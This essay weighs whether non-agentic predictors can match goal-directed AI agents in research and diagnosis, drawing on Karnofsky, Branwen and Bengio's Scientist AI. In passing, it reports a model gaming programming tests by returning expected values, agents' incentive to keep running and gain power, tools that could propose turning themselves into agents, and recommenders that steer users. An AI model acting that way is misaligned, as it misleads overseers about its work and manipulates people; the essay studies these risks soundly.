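# Can non-agentic AI match goal-directed agents in scientific research, medical diagnosis and risk assessment?

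## What separates a predictor from an agent

Non-agentic AI estimates, classifies or explains without pursuing goals. A program that reads a chest X-ray and returns the probability of pneumonia is non-agentic. A doctor could tell an agent to find out why a patient is ill, and it would search the records, order tests and stop when it had enough information. The leading AI companies now put much of their effort into agents. The debate over whether the most valuable uses of AI require agents began before any such agents existed.

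*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that a system pursuing almost any goal has reason to keep itself running and gain power, since both help it achieve the goal, and that nobody yet knows how to set an agent's goals to rule this out. It also argues that AI could bring its benefits in the areas society cares about most, including healthcare and scientific research, through understanding alone. If that is right, the risks of building agents become much harder to justify, because predictors could provide the same benefits, but if it is wrong, giving up agents would also mean giving up some cures. Much of the dispute therefore depends on the capability gap, which is the measurable difference in results between the best non-agentic system and the best agent on the same task with the same resources.

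### Oracles and tools

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examined Oracle AI, a system that acts on the world only by answering questions, and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. The same year Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, objected in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that such discussions assumed the AI would be a confined agent. He proposed instead what he called a tool, something more like Google Maps, which scores many routes and displays the best one for the driver to take or ignore. On his account, tools and agents both begin by calculating which action would maximise some quantity given a fixed body of data. A tool then reports the calculation, along with alternatives and likely consequences, while an agent executes the action. Programmers can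 leave out the execution wherever they can separate it from the calculation, and Karnofsky thought that nearly all modern software allowed this.

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) compares oracles and tools with "genies", which carry out one command and wait for the next, and "sovereigns", which act on their own to pursue long-term goals. According to *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, Bostrom held that each kind could more or less emulate the others, so they do not differ in what they can ultimately do. Even so, a tool could still be slower, more expensive or worse before reaching that limit.

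The same summary reprints an objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute Karnofsky was criticising. Yudkowsky argued that an AI needs goals even to answer questions, because it must pick an answer from a vast space of possible ones and plan how to acquire knowledge. The point about picking answers seems weaker. Picking an answer is a search, and *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes prediction as search through hypotheses and planning as search through policies, meaning rules for acting. But a search for the hypothesis that best fits the data can run without scoring what happens after someone reads the result. The point about acquiring knowledge is harder to dismiss, since somebody or something has to choose what to look at next. Later writers took firmer versions of both positions. Gwern Branwen argued in an essay that agents will outperform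 tools, while Bengio's group proposed Scientist AI, an approach to research without agents.

### Training, running and reach

Researchers disagree on what an agent is. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) cites the textbook definition by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, under which an agent is anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, including a thermostat. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also requires planning, multi-step tasks with uncertain outcomes, and little or no human oversight. Other researchers treat agency as a matter of degree. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade systems on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) builds on a spectrum with five components.

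Agency is probably a matter of degree, but a comparison needs fixed definitions. A predictor returns an estimate or answer for a given input and does nothing else. An oracle is a predictor that answers open-ended questions in language. This definition is narrower than the one used in 2012, when an oracle could also be a confined agent. An agent chooses a series of actions towards a goal and adjusts them to what it observes.

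Bengio and colleagues break agency into three "pillars", each a matter of degree, and argue that a system needs all three to pose the dangers they describe. Affordances are the actions open to a system; a person with locked-in syndrome has none, however intelligent. Goal-directedness is a preference for one outcome over another, all else being equal. Intelligence is knowledge and the ability to reason with it. Intelligence doesn't separate predictors from agents, since developers want as much of it as they can get in either. A system's goals and affordances come from three things that engineers can set separately: how they train it, how they run it, and what they give it access to.

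Training can fit a system to data or reward it for results. For example, a classifier that estimates whether a fever comes from a bacterial infection can be trained by log-likelihood, a standard method that scores the program on each past patient by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true diagnosis. If 30% of patients with a certain record had a bacterial infection, the average score is highest when the program's estimate for them is exactly 0.30. Bengio and colleagues count such a classifier as having no goal. If the developers worry about missed infections, they might give the infected patients double weight. With *p* as the true share, the best-scoring estimate becomes 2*p*/(1 + *p*), and the program returns 0.46 for the same patients. On their account, that is already a preference. It is an odd and harmless thing to call a goal, but the distinction is sensible, because 0.30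 depends only on the data, while 0.46 also depends on what the developers want. A hospital could keep the undistorted estimate and get the same caution by treating patients at a lower probability of infection.

Reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward, goes much further towards producing an agent than fitting data does. A chess program trained to win prefers winning to losing. Developers first train language models to fit human text, then usually add reinforcement learning by rewarding answers that people rate highly.

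How a system is run is separate from how it was trained. It may answer one query and keep nothing afterwards, or it may run in a loop with memory. A loop can supply a goal that training did not. Bengio and colleagues point out that even a language model with no reward training becomes goal-directed if a program writes the goal into every prompt, since the model then produces what a person with that goal would presumably have written. The loop can also be hidden from the user, who sees one question and one answer whether or not there is a loop inside the system. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026) classes an oracle as agentic if it breaks a goal into parts, generates intermediate queries, revises its plan and decides when to stop, even with no access to anything outside itself.

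A system's reach can be limited to showing text on a screen, or it can extend to web search, a hospital's ordering system or laboratory robots. Even a system that only shows text has some reach if a person reads the text and may act on it.

A system is non-agentic if its developers did not train it to bring about outcomes in the world and nobody runs it in a loop where it chooses its own actions. Many systems meet only one of these conditions. A commercial chatbot giving a single reply about a fever usually meets the second but not the first, because its developers rewarded it for its effect on raters. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a serious failing, since such rewards select for answers that steer people. A good score from such a chatbot is evidence that one reply can be enough, but not that a model without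 reward training would have done as well.

### One fever, five configurations

Suppose a patient arrives at a clinic with a temperature of 39 °C and the staff want to know the cause. AI could take part in at least five ways, each leaving more of the work to the machine than the one before.

1. A trained classifier takes a fixed set of inputs, such as temperature, age and white-cell count, and returns the probability of a bacterial infection. Malaria is outside its range unless the developers put it in.
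2. A language model answers once. The doctor pastes in the notes and gets back a list of possible causes with a probability for each. If the notes omit a recent trip to Ghana, the answer may mention that travel would matter, but there the exchange ends.
3. A model makes suggestions and a person carries them out. The model's output recommends a blood film for malaria; the doctor agrees, takes the blood and types in the result, and the model returns a revised list. This is Karnofsky's tool.
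4. A model sits inside a fixed scaffold, which is ordinary program code that decides when to call the model and what to do with its answers. The code might ask for probabilities, order whichever of eight permitted tests should reduce the uncertainty most, feed the result back, and repeat until one cause passes 90% or three tests have come back. Then it pages a doctor.
5. A model chooses its own steps. It has an instruction to find the cause and access to the records and the ordering system, and it settles for itself whether to look up travel history, message the patient, request a scan or stop.

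Software developers care most about the boundary between the fixed scaffold and the self-directed model. Anthropic's 2024 guide *Building effective agents* calls a system a workflow if it follows "predefined code paths" and an agent if the language model directs its own process. But usage is loose. Anthropic groups both under "agentic systems", and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "scaffolding" for the tools and code that turn a model into an agent, so the word "scaffold" alone doesn't show whether the code or the model picks the next step.

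The two camps are also most likely to misunderstand each other over the fixed scaffold. It runs a closed loop, in which the result of each step decides the next, and from the outside it looks much like an agent with a small set of actions. Bengio and colleagues (2026) put any agency the system needs into this kind of code, which people can read and audit, and keep the model itself a pure predictor. They concede that their safety guarantees for the predictor do not prevent its use in an agentic system. A sceptic can fairly call the combination of scaffold and predictor an agent. The two sides can still test whether choosing the next step requires a model with goals, or whether forty lines of code and a good set of probabilities are enough.

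In that guide, Anthropic advised developers to start with the simplest arrangement. It found that single calls to a model, with some retrieved documents and examples, are usually enough for many applications. It recommended agents for open-ended problems where nobody can predict the number of steps or write down the path in advance. Agents cost more, and their errors can compound. This advice reflects a supplier's experience with commercial customers, and the balance between single calls and agents may have shifted since. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that the complexity of the software tasks agents can complete doubles roughly every seven months.

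### Four jobs

To find the cause of a fever and act on it, someone or something has to judge the available evidence, choose what further evidence to get, carry out the steps, and decide what to do about the patient. The same four jobs arise when a chemist tries to improve a reaction or a bank decides whether to approve a loan. For the fever, the jobs are divided as follows.

| Configuration | Judging given evidence | Choosing what evidence to get | Carrying out steps | Deciding what to do |
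|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | Model | Developers, in advance | Staff | Doctor |
| Language model answering once | Model | Doctor | Staff | Doctor |
| Suggestions to a person | Model | Model proposes, doctor approves | Staff | Doctor |
| Fixed scaffold | Model | Code, using the model's estimates | Code places orders, staff do the tests | Doctor |
| Self-directed model | Model | Model | Model places orders, staff do the tests | Doctor, or the model if the clinic allows it |

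The model judges the evidence in every row. So if agents have an advantage, it must come from the other three columns, or from reward training that made the model better at judging evidence. Deciding what to do requires weighing the harm of a missed case of malaria against that of a needless course of drugs. A doctor can make that comparison, or a written threshold can reflect it. Carrying out the steps often depends on manual work and equipment.

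Most of the argument is about choosing the evidence. Some of Karnofsky's critics told him that a tool would have to collect data, which is what agents do. Karnofsky replied that a tool takes its data as fixed and, where more data would help, can report what to collect and why. People could stop reviewing such proposals, field by field, once experience showed it was safe. Until then, the reviews take human time. *Superintelligence 15* treats human oversight and goal-directedness as rough substitutes, since the more people direct a machine, the less it has to direct itself. It notes that a daily check might take almost no time, while approving every internal choice could be prohibitively slow. Approving three blood tests would add little to a clinic's work, but approving every step of a search with thousands of steps could take too long.

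### Making the comparison fair

A measured gap between a predictor and an agent means little unless four things are equal. One is the base model. Comparing a 2018 classifier with an agent built on a 2026 language model mostly measures eight years of progress. Another is information. An agent that ordered the malaria film has seen a result that the predictor hasn't, so to compare their judgement, the predictor should get the agent's finished record. It is just as easy to give the predictor too much credit. If a case file already includes the film, a doctor decided to order it, so a predictor that does well on the file hasn't shown that it could choose the test itself.

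The predictor and the agent should also get the same amount of computing. If the agent calls the model fifty times, the predictor should have fifty calls too, perhaps to answer the question repeatedly and pool the results. Human labour is the easiest input to overlook. If a doctor carries out a model's suggestions, the model may match an agent on accuracy but take an hour of the doctor's time, and whether that counts as a tie depends on what the hour costs.

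A common measure of how well a system judges the evidence it is given is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a risk score ranks a random person who has the outcome above a random person who does not; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose a program estimates the probability of bacterial infection for five patients with fevers. The two who turn out to be infected scored 0.80 and 0.40, and the other three scored 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. That makes six pairs of one infected and one uninfected patient. The patient at 0.80 outranks all three uninfected patients, and the patient at 0.40 outranks two of them. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tied pair would count as half.

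AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave it at 0.83. A doctor who treats everyone above 0.50 would treat one infected patient and one uninfected patient using the original scores, and send the other infected patient home. Using the halved scores, the same doctor would treat nobody. AUROC also measures performance only on the evidence supplied, so a program could reach 1.0 on complete records and still be of little use on a patient's first day, before anyone has ordered the tests.

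## Gwern Branwen's argument that agents will outperform tools

Karnofsky expected a tool to be extraordinarily useful even though people would carry out its recommendations themselves. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* disputes this. Branwen uses "tool" to mean a system that people train on data and then question, such as a classifier that picks out promising drug molecules for doctors to test. He thinks agents will outperform such systems partly because checking and carrying out each recommendation takes people time and money. He also thinks agents will be more intelligent, because a system that chooses its own data, computations and experiments learns more from the same resources.

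If Branwen is right only about agents' economic advantage, a society worried about agents could pay more to use predictors and get the same answers. If agents are also more intelligent, predictors may be unable to provide some of those answers, however much is spent on them.

### The cost of a person in the loop

The economic half of Branwen's argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about the limit on how much a process can gain from speeding up one of its steps. If a trading program takes one second to spot a trade and a person takes another second to approve it, making the program a hundred times faster cuts the total from 2 seconds to 1.01, with the person accounting for 99% of the remaining delay. No further improvement to the program can make the whole process more than twice as fast as it was originally. So the better the AI gets, the more a firm gains by removing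 the person, and Branwen expects some firms to accept an AI that is worse in other respects if it doesn't have to wait for anyone.

People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", a person and a chess program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. By about 2007, according to Branwen, teams increasingly won because the person on the other team made a mistake, such as clicking on the wrong square. He adds that people who rarely overrule a machine lose the skill to do so, like drivers who follow satellite navigation.

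Branwen's best commercial example is YouTube, which switched from a recommender that predicted the next video a user would watch to one that used reinforcement learning. The lead researcher said in a 2019 talk that this was YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years. The new system took account of the later effects of each recommendation, which predictive models ignore, and could "lead the users toward a different state". This is an advantage for an agent, at least by YouTube's measure of success, but it is also the kind of steering that Bengio's group wants to avoid.

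The delay matters less when other steps take much longer. In the drug example, if a trial lasts two years and a committee takes a week to approve the AI's choice of molecule, removing the committee shortens the process by about 1%. Removing the person also doesn't always require an agent, since a fixed rule can buy without approval whenever a predictor's estimate passes some threshold. Branwen acknowledges that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, though he thinks there will always be pressure to adopt them.

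### Choosing what to learn from

Branwen starts the intelligence half of his argument with what he calls a trivial proof. An agent can act as a tool by taking no actions except to communicate. The best agent therefore always does at least as well as the best tool, and it can do better when other actions help.

The proof that an agent can do at least as well as a tool holds for ideal systems, but it is weak evidence about real ones. Branwen says the agent must have enough data to learn when acting is useless, and must look far enough ahead for its exploration to be worthwhile. He also concedes that agents are harder to build and can need far more computing power to train. A hospital with 500 patient records can't assume that its agent has learned when not to act. As Branwen notes, the proof also allows for agents and tools to be equally capable, so he still has to show that choosing actions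 makes an agent more capable.

Most of the essay lists places where choosing actions well improves a system's results. A neural network can choose which parts of its input to concentrate on, a technique called attention, and how long to keep computing. Something also has to choose the network's design before training, and the examples and the size of each adjustment during training. Branwen calls all of these actions, and there is good evidence that doing them well helps. But most people would not call many of them agency. The networks behind language models use attention even when they only predict the next word, and they learn where to direct it from their prediction errors. Branwen even counts experimental designs that statisticians fix entirely in advance. If agency includes all this, then almost every modern predictor already has some, and we can't tell from its benefits whether predictors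 need goals.

His stronger evidence comes from active learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program chooses which examples to have labelled. Suppose an alloy turns brittle once the share of some additive passes a cut-off, and an engineer wants to find that cut-off to within 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each test of a sample gives one label, brittle or sound. If the samples contain random amounts of additive, the engineer has to keep testing until one happens to fall near the cut-off. The chance that 1,000 samples all miss the stretch of 0.001 just below it is 0.999 to the power 1,000, or 37%. With 3,000 samples it is 5%. An evenly spaced grid with samples 0.001 apart still takes 999 samples.

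If the engineer can choose each sample after seeing the previous result, ten are enough. The engineer tests the first at 0.5. If that sample is sound, the cut-off lies in the upper half, so the next test is at 0.75. Each test halves the remaining interval, which is 1/1,024 wide after ten tests.

In general, reaching an error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε labels if the examples are picked at random, but only about log₂(1/ε) if the learner chooses them. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) gives 1/ε as a lower bound for passive learning, so a cleverer analysis of the random samples would not close the gap. The gap widens as the target error shrinks. Dasgupta notes in *Two faces of active learning* that halving needs about 20 labels where random sampling needs a million.

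### Where choosing saves little

Real tests sometimes give the wrong result, and a single wrong result sends simple halving into the wrong half for good. The engineer can avoid this by keeping a probability for every possible position of the cut-off and testing at the point that splits the total probability in two. *Noisy Sorting Capacity* (2022) gives the number of tests needed as about log₂ *n* / (1 − *H*(*p*)), where *n* is the number of possible positions, *p* is the share of wrong results, and *H*(*p*) is the uncertainty, in bits, of a coin that lands heads with probability *p*. The formula is exact only for very large *n*, but it shows the trend. With 1,000 positions, the engineer needs about 10 tests if no results are wrong, 19 if 10% are wrong, 53 if 25% are wrong and 343 if 40% are wrong. *Upper and Lower Error Bounds for Active Learning* proves that an adaptive method can still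 improve on passive learning even in a harder case, where results get closer to a coin flip the nearer the tests are to the cut-off, which is where halving puts them.

The savings shrink much more when no cut-off fits the data perfectly. If brittleness also depends on how fast the alloy cooled, for example, even the best cut-off misclassifies some share ν of samples. According to Dasgupta's survey, getting within ε of that best error takes on the order of ν/ε² random labels or ν²/ε² chosen ones, once ε is small. If the best cut-off is wrong 10% of the time and the engineer wants to come within 1% of that, she needs roughly 1,000 random labels or 100 chosen ones, ignoring constants. If the best cut-off is wrong 30% of the time, choosing saves only a factor of about three. For two decades researchers could prove even this saving only for some kinds of rule, until Hanneke proved it for all of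 them in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning*. So active learning does always help, as Branwen's argument would suggest, but on messy data it may reduce the number of labels by a factor of only three or ten, compared with a hundred in the textbook example.

Choosing which samples to test doesn't always help much, even when every label is right. Suppose the alloy is brittle only within a band 0.001 wide, somewhere between 0 and 1. A sound sample then rules out only bands near it. Dasgupta, in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning*, shows that any strategy has to check about half of the possible bands to have an even chance of finding the right one, which here means 500 tests. If the band instead covers a tenth of the scale, about ten random samples should hit it, and repeated halving then locates both edges quickly. Hanneke (2012), in *Activized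 Learning*, proved that, without noise, any passive method can be turned into an active one that eventually needs fewer labels, but that advantage may appear only after a long blind search.

A predictor trained on other alloys can shorten that search. If it estimates that the band is near 0.3, the engineer could skip hundreds of tests that even a clever choice of samples would not have avoided.

Choosing samples badly can also be worse than picking them at random. A common method is to request a label for the sample closest to the current best cut-off. Dasgupta gives an example in which the data fall into four groups along a line, with 90% of them in the outer two. The program becomes confident about a small group it has never sampled and settles on a cut-off with 5% error where 2.5% was possible, however many labels it requests. The remedy is to keep every cut-off that could still be right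 and request labels only for samples that those cut-offs would classify differently.

### Correlation and intervention

The case for acting is stronger for questions about cause and effect. Passive data are enough to find a cut-off eventually, though slowly, but they may never be enough to identify causes.

*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) uses an example of two quantities, A and B, that both follow bell-shaped (normal) distributions around zero. A has a variance of 1, B has a variance of 2 and the covariance between them is 1. One explanation is that A causes B, and B equals A plus independent noise with a variance of 1. Another is that B causes A, and A equals half of B plus independent noise with a variance of 0.5. In that case A's variance is ¼ × 2 + 0.5 = 1 and the covariance is ½ × 2 = 1, the same as before. The means, variances and covariance determine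 a joint normal distribution, so both explanations predict the same data, and no number of observations could distinguish them.

Now suppose an experimenter forces B to equal 5. A still averages 0 if A causes B, but averages 2.5 if B causes A. A single reading of 0.3 for A would favour the first explanation by about 85 to 1.

*The relative value of interventional and observational samples* (Lungu, Dhir and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for two variables. With passive data alone, the posterior (the probabilities of the competing explanations given the data) never converges on the true causal direction, and ends up at a value that depends on the analyst's starting assumptions. Once the data include interventions, the remaining uncertainty shrinks exponentially.

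The direction of causation can still sometimes be recovered from passive data if the noise isn't normally distributed, or if it has the same variance in both variables. *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (Mooij, Peters and colleagues, 2014) tested methods that look for such patterns on 100 real pairs of variables, such as the altitude and temperature of weather stations. One of the best methods got the direction right 63% of the time, give or take 10 points, compared with 50% by chance. The test was also easier than many real problems, because the researchers assumed that the two variables had no hidden cause in common. A shared cause, land area, probably explains why countries with more storks have more births.

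Someone has to intervene, but it doesn't have to be the AI. A predictor can learn from the results of an intervention, such as a clinical trial, without having ordered it. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested whether a system could also learn how to experiment from passive data alone. They trained a neural network to imitate an expert on puzzles with five linked variables. The expert first set each variable in turn to see what it affected, then used the results to maximize one of them. In the training puzzles, variable D never influenced variable E, but in the test puzzles E depended heavily on D. The network still scored close to the maximum, because it ran the experiments and used the results. In a version with ten variables and a cue showing which five mattered, it experimented on the right five, even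 in combinations it had never seen. A language model trained only to predict text could also learn such strategies from a few worked examples with explanations.

The network needed only passive training, but a follow-up experiment showed that it had to intervene during the test. It therefore meets only one of the conditions for being non-agentic. It was trained without rewards, but it ran in a loop where it chose its own actions. It also had a near-perfect expert to copy, which researchers working on unsolved problems don't have. Genewein and colleagues list another difficulty with learning to act from records of other people's decisions, which they call self-delusion. For example, suppose a doctor prescribes a malaria drug because she has seen the patient's blood film. A system that imitates her without seeing the film might prescribe the drug, then treat its own prescription as evidence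 that the patient has malaria.

### Loops without goals

Halving needs a loop but not an AI with goals. The rule takes the results so far and returns the midpoint of the remaining range. It would return the same midpoint whether the engineer hoped for a high cut-off or a low one. It has the goal of finding the cut-off only in the sense that a sorting program has the goal of sorting a list. The rule chooses only from tests that the engineer allows, and it ranks them only by how much they should narrow down the answer. The more general measure is expected information gain, the average reduction in uncertainty.

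The same goes for many of Branwen's other examples. He points out that a sequential trial, which checks its results as they come in, can often stop after a fraction of the patients that a fixed-size trial would need. But statisticians write the stopping rule before the trial begins, so the rule is a fixed scaffold, and a predictor could supply the probabilities it uses. Active learning is therefore good evidence for closed loops, and the example of A and B for interventions, but neither shows that the model itself has to pursue an outcome.

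Branwen would probably answer that halving is a toy problem, because anyone can list all the possible cut-offs and see which test to do next. A longer task with ten options at each of twenty steps has a hundred billion billion possible sequences, far too many to list, and most of them may give no sign of success. He gives the example of a robot arm. A collection of random movements would probably contain no successful grips, so a predictor would have nothing to learn from. The arm has to make its best attempt, learn from the result and try again. Branwen calls reinforcement learning a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch, but "the least bad way to learn how to control something complex".

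Branwen's best evidence is AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's top players at the board game Go. Its developers first trained it to predict the moves in human games, which brought it to the level of a professional. Then it played against itself and learned from winning and losing, which made it superhuman. Branwen's plausible explanation for the difference is that good players avoid terrible positions, so their games contain few examples of how to handle them, and a network that has learned only from those games can respond badly when an opponent forces it into such a position.

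This is a much better argument for goals than active learning is. How well it applies to a field depends on how easily a system can practise there. A Go program can play millions of games at no risk, each with an undisputed winner, while a three-year research project produces one result, and experts may argue about what it means. Software, mathematics and well-simulated physics are closer to Go. In other fields, it is an open question whether a policy learned by reward chooses better than a fixed rule with good probabilities. Answering it requires measured results from real experiments.

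### Reasoning models

Reasoning models are a borderline case between tools and agents. Developers train these language models by reinforcement learning, and the models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Yet they can answer a question in one turn without interacting with anything outside the conversation.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek built a reasoning model. DeepSeek started with a base model, which had learned only to predict text, and used reinforcement learning to turn it into a first version, R1-Zero, without human examples of reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that the rewards followed simple rules, which checked whether the final answer matched the known one, the code ran correctly and the output had the right format. R1-Zero reasoned well, but it mixed languages and was hard to read. For the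 full R1, DeepSeek gave the model thousands of worked examples before the reinforcement learning, trained it on about 800,000 more samples afterwards, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded it for being helpful and harmless.

When R1 answers a single question without tools, it runs much like an oracle. But it decides what to work out next and when to stop, which *Computing with Agentic Oracles* would count as agentic. R1-Zero is closer to a non-agentic system than R1 is, although both learned from rewards, because R1 was also rewarded for answers people prefer. That reward depends on an answer's effect on people, while a reward for matching an answer key depends only on the text.

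These models are fair evidence for Branwen's argument. He predicted that systems would get better at answering questions by learning to direct their own computation, and that is roughly what happened. Critics can reply that the models don't need to act in the world to show this improvement, and that reward added less than it seems. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared base models with their reward-trained versions by pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. It found that all the reasoning paths of the reward-trained models were already present in the base models, and that on some problems only the base model still had a correct path.

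The value of repeated attempts depends on whether anyone can recognise the right answer. Suppose a base model solves a problem in 2% of its attempts, and reward training raises that to 60%. Given 256 attempts, the base model has a 99% chance of being right at least once. If the problem is to write a computer program or a formal proof, code can check all 256 attempts and keep one that works. There is no such check for diagnosing a patient with a fever, so the model that is right 60% of the time would be much more useful. Reward training could therefore matter a lot for diagnosis even if it added no new reasoning.

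Later work also suggests that the 2025 result reflects how developers usually apply rewards. If a model fails a problem on every attempt, all the attempts earn the same reward and there is nothing to strengthen. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that avoids this. It finds problems at the edge of what the model can do, gives the model some guidance from a teacher on a small number of them, and applies rewards once some attempts succeed. This raised pass@256 more consistently than ordinary reward training. The result counts against the view that rewards can only bring out what a base model already has. But the new reasoning came from the teacher and the rewards then reinforced it, so this isn't a clear case of a system discovering things by trial and error.

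AIs can also learn unwanted behavior from rewards. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training AIs to be more effective tends to make them more driven and agent-like. Its examples include Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected values instead of solving the problem. This cheating is weaker evidence of a general drive than the website suggests, but it does show that rewarding correct answers can produce something other than better reasoning.

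### Whether tools turn into agents

Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the 2012 paper on Oracle AI, made a different argument under a title similar to Branwen's, *Tools want to become agents*. He imagines asking a tool for the best plan to achieve some goal with its owner's resources. Those resources include the tool itself, which may be more capable than anything else the owner has. So for almost any goal, the best plan may be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. The plan could also be less explicit, such as copying the tool's software into another design or arranging for people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

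One commenter objected that a tool told to do a finite task and stop would not create an agent, because that would disobey the instruction to stop. Armstrong replied that the tool could suggest a plan that would turn it into an agent, and then stop as instructed. That seems right, and it doesn't require the tool to have desires, since a neutral search for the best plan could return this one. But the argument applies only to systems that search over open-ended plans and have enough information about themselves to include themselves in those plans. A fever classifier can't suggest turning itself into an agent, and neither can a scaffold that picks from eight blood tests. Armstrong also assumes that an agent would achieve the goal better than people following a tool's advice, so his argument is a reason to be careful with planning tools but not separate evidence that agents are more capable.

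Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind think that high intelligence can in theory be separated from agency, and that an AI may not need to be an agent to achieve superhuman performance. But they expect the most influential systems to be fully autonomous agents anyway, because human feedback is slow and expensive and there is strong pressure to do without it. In effect, they accept Branwen's economic argument for agents without assuming that agents will always be more intelligent.

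They also doubt that an oracle in regular use would stay as passive as its definition suggests. In their view, a language model that keeps answering questions in a persistent world is an agent whose only actions are pieces of text. Even if its sole aim were to minimise its future prediction errors, it would have an incentive to make the world more predictable or to lead its users towards easier questions. Branwen makes a related point about Google Maps, Karnofsky's example of a harmless tool. Its directions change the traffic it is trying to predict. Google presumably also tests variations of the product and keeps the ones people use most, a process that selects the software for its effect on drivers even if no programmer gave it a goal.

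## Scientist AI: a proposal for research without agents

Halving shows that a simple rule can choose the next test if something else supplies good probabilities. Scientist AI, which the Montreal computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025, would apply a similar principle to scientific research. They claim that researchers can use probabilistic predictions to design experiments, "obviating the need for reinforcement learning agents in scientific discovery". Bengio, who leads the work, launched a non-profit called LawZero in June 2025 to build the system. It had $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*.

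The claim for Scientist AI extends to choosing experiments, where agents should have a large advantage if Branwen is right. This goes further than saying that predictors are useful to scientists, which nobody disputes.

### Theories and answers

Scientist AI has two main parts. A theory generator, which Bengio and colleagues call the world model, produces possible explanations for the available data. An inference machine then uses those explanations to answer questions.

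The theory generator should sample from the posterior, which means producing each theory in proportion to its probability given the data. That probability is proportional to the theory's prior probability multiplied by the probability of the data under the theory. The prior favours simplicity, halving with every extra bit needed to write the theory down. A theory ten bits longer than its rival starts out 1,024 times less probable, and becomes equally probable only if it makes the observed data 1,024 times more likely than its rival does.

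Bengio and colleagues would use a GFlowNet (generative flow network) to train the generator. A GFlowNet is a neural network that produces objects at random, each with a probability proportional to its score. If three theories score 6, 3 and 1, a well-trained GFlowNet produces them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. An ordinary reinforcement learning system with the same scores as rewards would maximize its reward by always producing the first. In research it helps to keep the others, because a chemist who never hears of the second theory can't design a test to rule it out.

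The inference machine takes a question and a possible answer and returns the answer's probability. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, it might return 0.05 for the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. Language models also calculate probabilities, but of the next words in a text, which depend on how people write about rain as well as on the weather. The inference machine should instead average the forecasts of all the theories, weighted by their posterior probabilities. If a theory with a 90% posterior probability gives some result a probability of 0.9, and the only other theory gives it 0.1, the machine returns 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

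Bengio and colleagues expect that separating theories from answers will greatly reduce the amount of data needed. Their example is Go, whose rules fit on a page although playing well takes a large neural network. They argue that AlphaGo became superhuman because its developers could generate practice games from the rules, and so didn't depend on records of human games. Branwen cites AlphaGo as evidence for training by reward. Both can be right about AlphaGo, but scientists have to discover the rules of what they study. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that systems with explicit world models have generally done less well when they had to learn the model themselves.

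### The research cycle

The proposed research cycle starts with data. The theory generator turns the data into competing explanations, each with a probability. An experiment generator then proposes experiments that should help to decide between the explanations, and the predictor screens the proposals for danger. People carry out or simulate the experiments and decide what to do with the findings. The results become part of the data, and the cycle starts again.

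The experiment generator ranks experiments by expected information gain. The paper avoids equations, but the standard formula is:

EIG(*e*) = *H*(*T*) − Σ *P*(*o* | *e*) × *H*(*T* | *o*, *e*)

Here *e* is an experiment, *T* is the set of competing theories, and the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*. *H* is uncertainty in bits, calculated as −Σ *p* log₂ *p* over the probabilities *p* of the theories. The formula subtracts the average uncertainty after the experiment from the uncertainty before it.

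Suppose a catalyst in a chemical plant keeps failing, and the chemists assign a 50% probability to each of two theories. Either sulphur in the gas is poisoning the catalyst or heat is damaging it. Their uncertainty about the cause is 1 bit.

In experiment 1, the chemists run a fresh catalyst on gas without sulphur. It survives with probability 0.9 if sulphur was the problem and 0.1 if heat was. If it survives, the probability of the sulphur theory rises to 90%; if it fails, the probability of the heat theory rises to 90%. Either way, the remaining uncertainty is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or 0.47 bits, so the expected information gain is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

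In experiment 2, they check a used catalyst for a discolouration that appears with probability 0.6 if sulphur is the problem and 0.4 if heat is. Whatever they find, the probability of the leading theory rises only to 60%, which leaves 0.97 bits of uncertainty, so the expected gain is 0.03 bits. The chemists would have to check about 28 separate samples to expect to learn as much as from one run of experiment 1.

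Beforehand, both experiments have a 50% chance of a positive result, so a chemist who picked the one with the least predictable result would have no reason to prefer either. The formula gives them different values because it depends on how much the two theories' predictions differ. Like the halving rule, it doesn't depend on which answer anyone hopes for.

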